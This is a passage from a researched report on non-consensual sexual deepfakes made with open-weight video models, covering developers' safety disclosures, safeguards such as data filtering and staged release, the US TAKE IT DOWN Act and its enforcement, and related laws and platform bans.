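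The centre's estimate depends more on definitions than on sampling. The centre counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it could not tell how many images were made without consent because it did not see the prompts or original photographs. Its estimate averages about 11,400 images an hour. Kamachee and colleagues cite a separate analysis that put the peak at 7,751 an hour.

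xAI limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. A hosted service can do a great deal of harm in a short time because anyone with an account can use it, but its operator can also change it for everyone at once.

### What developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues also read the developers' technical reports on the ten families, looking for five kinds of precaution against NCII. They found very little:

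| Precaution | Families whose developers mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material out of the training data | Wan 2.x, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1 |
| Further training to remove an ability or make it harder to restore | Cosmos |
| Tests of what the model will produce | CogVideoX |
| Staged release | none |
| A licence term on NCII | Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera, Cosmos |

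Every mention of data filtering was shorter than a paragraph. NVIDIA disclosed the most, covering three of the five points for Cosmos. The report on LTX-Video, LTX-2's predecessor, mentioned none of them.

No developer reported testing its model after someone had fine-tuned it to produce harmful material. This is a serious gap because Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at sexual content, and a test of the original model can't show what it will do with an adapter loaded.

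Companies may have taken safety measures that their reports don't mention. The researchers read only English documents. They also wrote to all ten developers for more information, but only the CogVideoX team replied, briefly confirming that it had done some filtering and testing.

Alibaba's disclosure is a single sentence in *Wan*, which reports that an internal safety model gave all the training data an NSFW score and that the team used the scores to filter out inappropriate content. It doesn't state the threshold or how much was removed. Kamachee and colleagues conclude from Wan's popularity for pornography that the filter was not a strong safeguard. That seems right as a judgement of the result, though outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed material or adapters reintroduced it.

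However, *Wan* also reports that Alibaba built a model to write detailed captions for its training videos and trained it to recognise celebrities. The team gathered pictures of thousands of celebrities, landmarks and film characters, and picked an image-matching tool that was especially good with Chinese celebrities. A generator trained on captions that name people can learn to connect the names with the faces. This would mainly put famous people at risk, while image-to-video is the bigger risk for anyone else.

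Tencent appears to have been no more careful with its newer model. The data section of the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* describes how the team cut more than 10 million hours of video down to about 800 million clips. It lists filters for collages, borders, nearly static scenes, poor picture quality and unattractive footage, but none for sexual content. The list may be incomplete, because the team built on data pipelines from two earlier Tencent models.

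### Safeguards that survive a download

Users can delete an external filter, so a lasting safeguard has to change the weights or delay their release. Filtering the training data has the best real-world evidence, which comes from Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. Version 1, released in August 2022, was trained on web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. For version 2, released that November, the company filtered adult content out of the training data.

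Kamachee and colleagues compared the two on Civitai. Searches for sexual images returned at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. Much of that gap reflects the fact that version 2 was less popular for every purpose. The counts of fine-tuned models help to separate the two effects:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual fine-tuned models | 37,075 | 186 |
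| Sexual models per non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Implied number of non-sexual models | about 75,700 | about 930 |

Version 1 had 199 times as many sexual models and about 81 times as many of the other kind, so popularity leaves a factor of about 2.5 (199/81) unexplained.

Filtering probably had a larger effect than that, because it was one reason version 2 was unpopular. A Reddit user quoted in the paper wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, so the filter was not the only cause. Still, a company that filters its data risks losing users to competitors that don't.

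Filtering raises the effort required but does not make misuse impossible, as the 186 sexual models based on version 2 show.

In a second approach, unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it stops producing a certain kind of content but keeps its other abilities. Most unlearning methods are fragile, and unusual prompts or fine-tuning on a few examples can bring the content back. Newer methods try to resist this fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues cite one, by Abdalla and others, that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and still let the model learn harmless ones, though an attacker can train for longer. Most of this research is on image models. The same techniques can be applied to video generators, but it is unknown how well they would resist the hobbyists who make adapters for Wan.

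In a staged release, a developer first offers the model as a hosted service and watches how people misuse it. It can then let outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers, and perhaps publish some of the layers, before it releases all the weights. At each stage it can still fix the problems it finds, for example by unlearning. Lightricks ran LTX-2 as a hosted service for about three months before publishing the weights, but a delay protects people only if the company uses it to look for misuse and acts on what it learns. None of the ten developers reported trying staged release, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

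### Whether safeguards come too late

Wan is already on many people's computers, and nobody can withdraw those copies. One could argue that a safeguard in the next model is therefore pointless, because anyone who wants to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) will use Wan instead.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that most of the benefit comes from deterring casual users. Many people who make NCII are teenagers, who may not bother if the tools are difficult to use. The researchers compare this with film and music piracy, which is also impossible to stop completely. They cite research in which legal sales rose by 11 to 14% after search engines removed links to pirated copies.

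The comparison with film piracy is imperfect because a pirate has to search again for each film, whereas someone needs to download a generator only once. A skilled user can also put a simple website in front of a modified model, which removes the difficulty for everyone else. This has already happened with images. Kamachee and colleagues describe dozens of "nudifier" apps that grew out of open image generators. Safeguards in the weights therefore deter casual users only if someone also acts against the sites and apps that package the models.

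A stronger argument against safeguards is that early releases stay in use. LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind the first Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train models that people still run. Wan will also stay in use for years, but so will each new model released without safeguards, and newer models are usually better. If stronger models are hard to misuse, people who make non-consensual intimate imagery are left with older models that produce less convincing video.

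Open weights also have benefits, so these problems alone don't amount to a case against them. Kamachee and colleagues accept that open models spread power beyond a few companies and allow independent safety research, and they think powerful ones are probably inevitable. Outsiders could make Wan run many times faster, as described earlier, only because they had its weights, and people who study unlearning need a model they can retrain. Some adults also want to make sexual material with the consent of everyone in it, and filtering the training data blocks them too.

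The researchers therefore recommend safeguards rather than a ban. One safeguard, staged release, would be much harder for a university group or a small developer than for a company such as Alibaba, which already runs hosted services and could monitor a model there for several months before publishing it.

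## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and other responses

President Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, on May 19, 2025. It applies to people who publish intimate images without consent and to the websites and apps that host them, but it does not require developers to adopt any of the safeguards described above. The criminal part took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rules.

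### What the Act makes a crime

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers real intimate images and also "digital forgeries", meaning ones that someone made or altered with AI or other software. To convict a person over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- The defendant knowingly published it through an online service.
- It shows an identifiable person, and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real image or video.
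- That person did not consent to its publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

Under the Act, agreeing to the making of a video does not count as agreeing to its publication. If the victim is under 18, prosecutors must show that the defendant wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire, but they do not have to prove harm or a lack of consent. The Act excludes material that counts as child pornography, which other federal laws already cover.

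The maximum prison terms are short:

| Offence | Victim is an adult | Victim is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

Courts must also order anyone convicted of a publishing offence to compensate their victims and give up any property they used to commit the crime.

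The Act does not define "publish". The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court could read the word as "make generally known", in which case sending a video to one person would not be a crime under the Act. But at least one federal court has treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing, in a case about another part of the same statute.

The requirement that a forgery look real is also open to dispute. A clip with visibly distorted hands might fail the test, and a defendant could claim that a visible "made with AI" label means a video doesn't meet the definition. Prosecutors don't seem to accept the argument about labels, since in June 2026 they seized a website whose landing page described its pictures as digitally altered. But a seizure warrant requires only probable cause, so that case did not settle whether a label exempts a video.

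### The 48-hour rule

Since May 19, 2026, victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) have been able to demand its removal without going to court. The rule applies to "covered platforms", which are websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry user-posted material, and any that host NCII as a regular part of their business. The rule exempts internet providers, email services and sites whose operators select most of the content.

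The victim, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The victim does not have to show harm, so this test is much easier to meet than the criminal one.

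The removal section refers only to "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section also mentions digital forgeries. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove AI-made material. The opposite reading seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces the rule, agrees. In a post for businesses, the FTC (2026) wrote that the rule covers images "real or fake" and threatened penalties of $53,088 per violation.

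### One video, step by step

Suppose a man downloads Wan 2.2 and a sexual adapter, animates a photograph of his former girlfriend on his own computer and posts the result on a public forum. The Act reaches only the later steps:

| Step | Does the Act reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba publishes the weights | No | A file of weights is not a depiction of anyone |
| A hobbyist shares the adapter | No | The same applies to an adapter |
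| The man generates the video | No | The offences are publishing and threatening to publish |
| He threatens to post it | Yes | Up to 18 months in prison, if he means to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress |
| He sends it to one friend | Unclear | The Act does not define "publish" |
| He posts it on the forum | Yes | Up to two years in prison, if prosecutors prove every element |
| The forum hosts it | Yes, after a valid request | The forum has 48 hours to remove it |
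| Another user posts a cropped copy | Yes for that user, doubtful for the forum | The copy is not identical |

Training the adapter on the woman's face would not change the second row, because the file would still contain only numbers. But sample pictures on its download page could count. Someone who trained the adapter for the man, knowing what he planned, might also be liable as an accomplice under general criminal law.

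The Act does not prohibit making or keeping the video at home, however convincing it is. Other federal laws would apply if the photograph showed a child. A federal appeals panel limited those laws in August 2026, holding that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) at home if it depicts no real child (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The defendant in that case still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

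The last row of the table matters most for open models. Cropping, mirroring or recompressing a clip changes the file, so software that looks for exact matches will miss it. Software that compares how clips look can catch many altered copies, but the Act does not clearly require platforms to use it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. The man can also run the generator again with different random noise to make a new video, which is not a copy of the old one. The woman would then have to find it and send another request.

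### Enforcement up to December 2026

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He made videos that showed one victim in sex acts with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also used the faces of boys from his community to make abuse videos. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, which suggests that he relied mainly on tools other people hosted. Some of those tools may have used open weights, but the Justice Department doesn't name them.

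A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole Fake Images and Real Victims* identifies his charge under the Act as publishing forgeries of adults, which carries at most two years. Most of the sentence must therefore be for his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that they posted thousands of images and videos of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew. The material drew millions of views, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026).

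By July, prosecutors had won three cases over manipulated images, and in all three the offender had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) takes that count from Court Watch, which doubted that the Act would work as well against someone who targets a single former partner or classmate. That doubt is reasonable, because federal prosecutors take few cases and are unlikely to prioritize a man with one victim and no record of threats.

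In the largest action, the Justice Department seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com in June, its first seizure under the Act. French investigators counted about 300,000 images on CFake and 7,000 videos, only about 2% of the collection, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). They also counted 14,000 people depicted and 4 million views a month. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested an alleged administrator in Nice.

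The FTC has responded to the Act mostly by sending letters. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, of their duties. On May 19 the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to submit them. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In its template letter, dated May 20, the FTC alleges that the recipient has no process for removing images from its platform, but adds that this is not a formal finding. The FTC does not tell the company to stop making fake nudes, because the Act gives the agency no power over the tool.

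In September the FTC was still inviting the public to file complaints (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The agency does not appear to have published a count of complaints or announced a fine under the rule.

### False reports, over-removal and encryption

Most criticism concerns the removal rule. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Before the Act became law, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the rule covers more material than the criminal provisions do and has too few protections against bad-faith requests.

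The act's text supports much of this. It sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the material no right to contest its removal. It also protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, while a platform that wrongly keeps something up risks a fine of $53,088. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of about $531, far more than a site is likely to earn from a typical clip. A cautious company will therefore remove nearly everything people report, including legal pornography and newsworthy images.

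The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC lists messaging apps among the services it covers. Operators of end-to-end encrypted services cannot search for copies of a reported video, because only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation fears that companies will respond by scanning messages or giving up encryption. The Act does not explicitly require either, since companies need only make reasonable efforts to find "known" copies. A company could also argue that a private messenger is not mainly a "forum" and so is not covered. The effect on encrypted services will depend largely on how strictly the FTC enforces the Act.

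Supporters give more weight to how little victims could often do before the Act. In *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, welcomes the complaint site as a direct way for survivors to hold platforms to account. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) stresses the new protections for minors in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the anti-pornography group NCOSE cites the domain seizures as proof that the government is enforcing the law. A platform can also restore a lawful video it removed by mistake, but a victim can't recall copies that spread while the platform was deciding.

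Neither side has good numbers on how the removal rule works in practice. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many are false, or how often they remove lawful content. Requiring this would have been a small burden and would have settled part of this dispute.

No court appears to have ruled on the 48-hour removal rule yet. The Act's criminal part looks fairly safe, since the highest courts of six states have upheld similar state laws against free-speech challenges, but those laws had no equivalent of the removal rule. A platform that the FTC sued could invoke Section 230, which shields websites from many claims over what their users post, and the Act does not state which law prevails. Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the platform published the material knowingly.

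### Laws aimed at tools and developers

Some laws cover steps that the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not, such as developing the generation tools. Arkansas Act 827, of April 2025, allows the state's attorney general to sue developers of image generation technology who lacked reasonable safeguards. For open-weight models, it is unclear whether a court would consider a filter that users can delete a reasonable safeguard. Collecting a judgment from a company in China would also be difficult.

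Minnesota banned "nudification" technology. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, considers both nudify apps and Grok's conduct indefensible but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad. Such a ban is hard to draft because the software that undresses someone in a photograph can be the same software that changes a coat into a jacket.

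The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. A 2022 federal law created a right to sue over real intimate images, but it does not mention AI-made ones, and courts have not settled whether it covers them. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 and sent it to the House. A right to sue would help the woman in the example even if no prosecutor took her case, provided she could identify the man and he could pay damages.

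In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence of making an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the person who makes the image never shares it. The offence came into force in England and Wales in February 2026. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out a further offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce CSAM. Because the offence covers only tools designed for that purpose, it would exclude a general model such as Wan but include an adapter that someone trained to make abuse videos. In December 2025 the government also announced plans to ban tools that undress people in images.

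The European Union has relied more on labels. Its AI Act requires developers to build machine-readable marks into AI output and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake. The disclosure duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use, so the man in the example would probably be exempt. A separate EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then publishing them without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

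China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require services there to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules affect Alibaba and Tencent when they run a generator for customers in China, but do little about someone in another country who runs the companies' published weights and can leave the labels out. A label also would not undo the harm of a sexual video, which can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

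### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Model-sharing sites can restrict adapters directly. In May 2025, just as the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, Civitai banned models that depict real people, under pressure from new laws and its payment processor. The Act covers pictures and videos, which Civitai also hosts, but not model files. A site that cannot take card payments loses much of its income, so the payment processor could get Civitai to ban these models even though the Act did not require it.

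The ban affected a large collection of models. The 2025 audit *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, found almost 35,000 downloadable image models made to depict particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women, some of them Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A person could make such a model from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes. The audit did not count video adapters, and a download does not prove that someone made a sexual picture.

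Users soon re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in July 2025, and Hugging Face was slow to remove them. The re-uploads equal about a seventh of the number of models in the audit. The ban probably made many models harder to find, which may have put off casual users, but a dedicated group could still re-upload the ones it wanted.

A ban on models of real people is also less effective against deepfake videos than against still images. With image-to-video, the victim's likeness comes from a photograph, so the sexual adapter need not depict anyone in particular and the ban does not cover it. To stop this use, a site would have to remove sexual adapters in general, including those used to make legal pornography.
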